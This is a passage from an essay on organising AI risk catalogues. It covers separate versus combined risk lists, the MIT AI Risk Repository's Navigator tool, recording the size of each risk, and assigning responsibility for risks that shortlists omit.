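Much of the case for separate lists concerns what people have to do, such as which tests a company must run before releasing a model, while much of the case for a combined list concerns what they need to know. People could therefore keep one broad catalogue and draw shorter lists from it for particular duties. The MIT AI Risk Repository team has built part of what this would need. Its tool, described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, lets researchers pick a subject and see the related risks, incidents and governance documents side by side.

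The catalogue would still need to record size, and a single size label per risk wouldn't be enough. An entry on biased hiring, for example, would have to give a range of sizes and describe what makes the harm grow. Slattery and colleagues call for research on the likelihood and severity of the risks they collected. Forecasters have already attempted this for catastrophic risks.

Whoever writes a shortlist of risks should also name who is responsible for the risks it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues partly do this by pointing to the UN panel, but a reader worried about bias would still have to check that the panel is addressing it.
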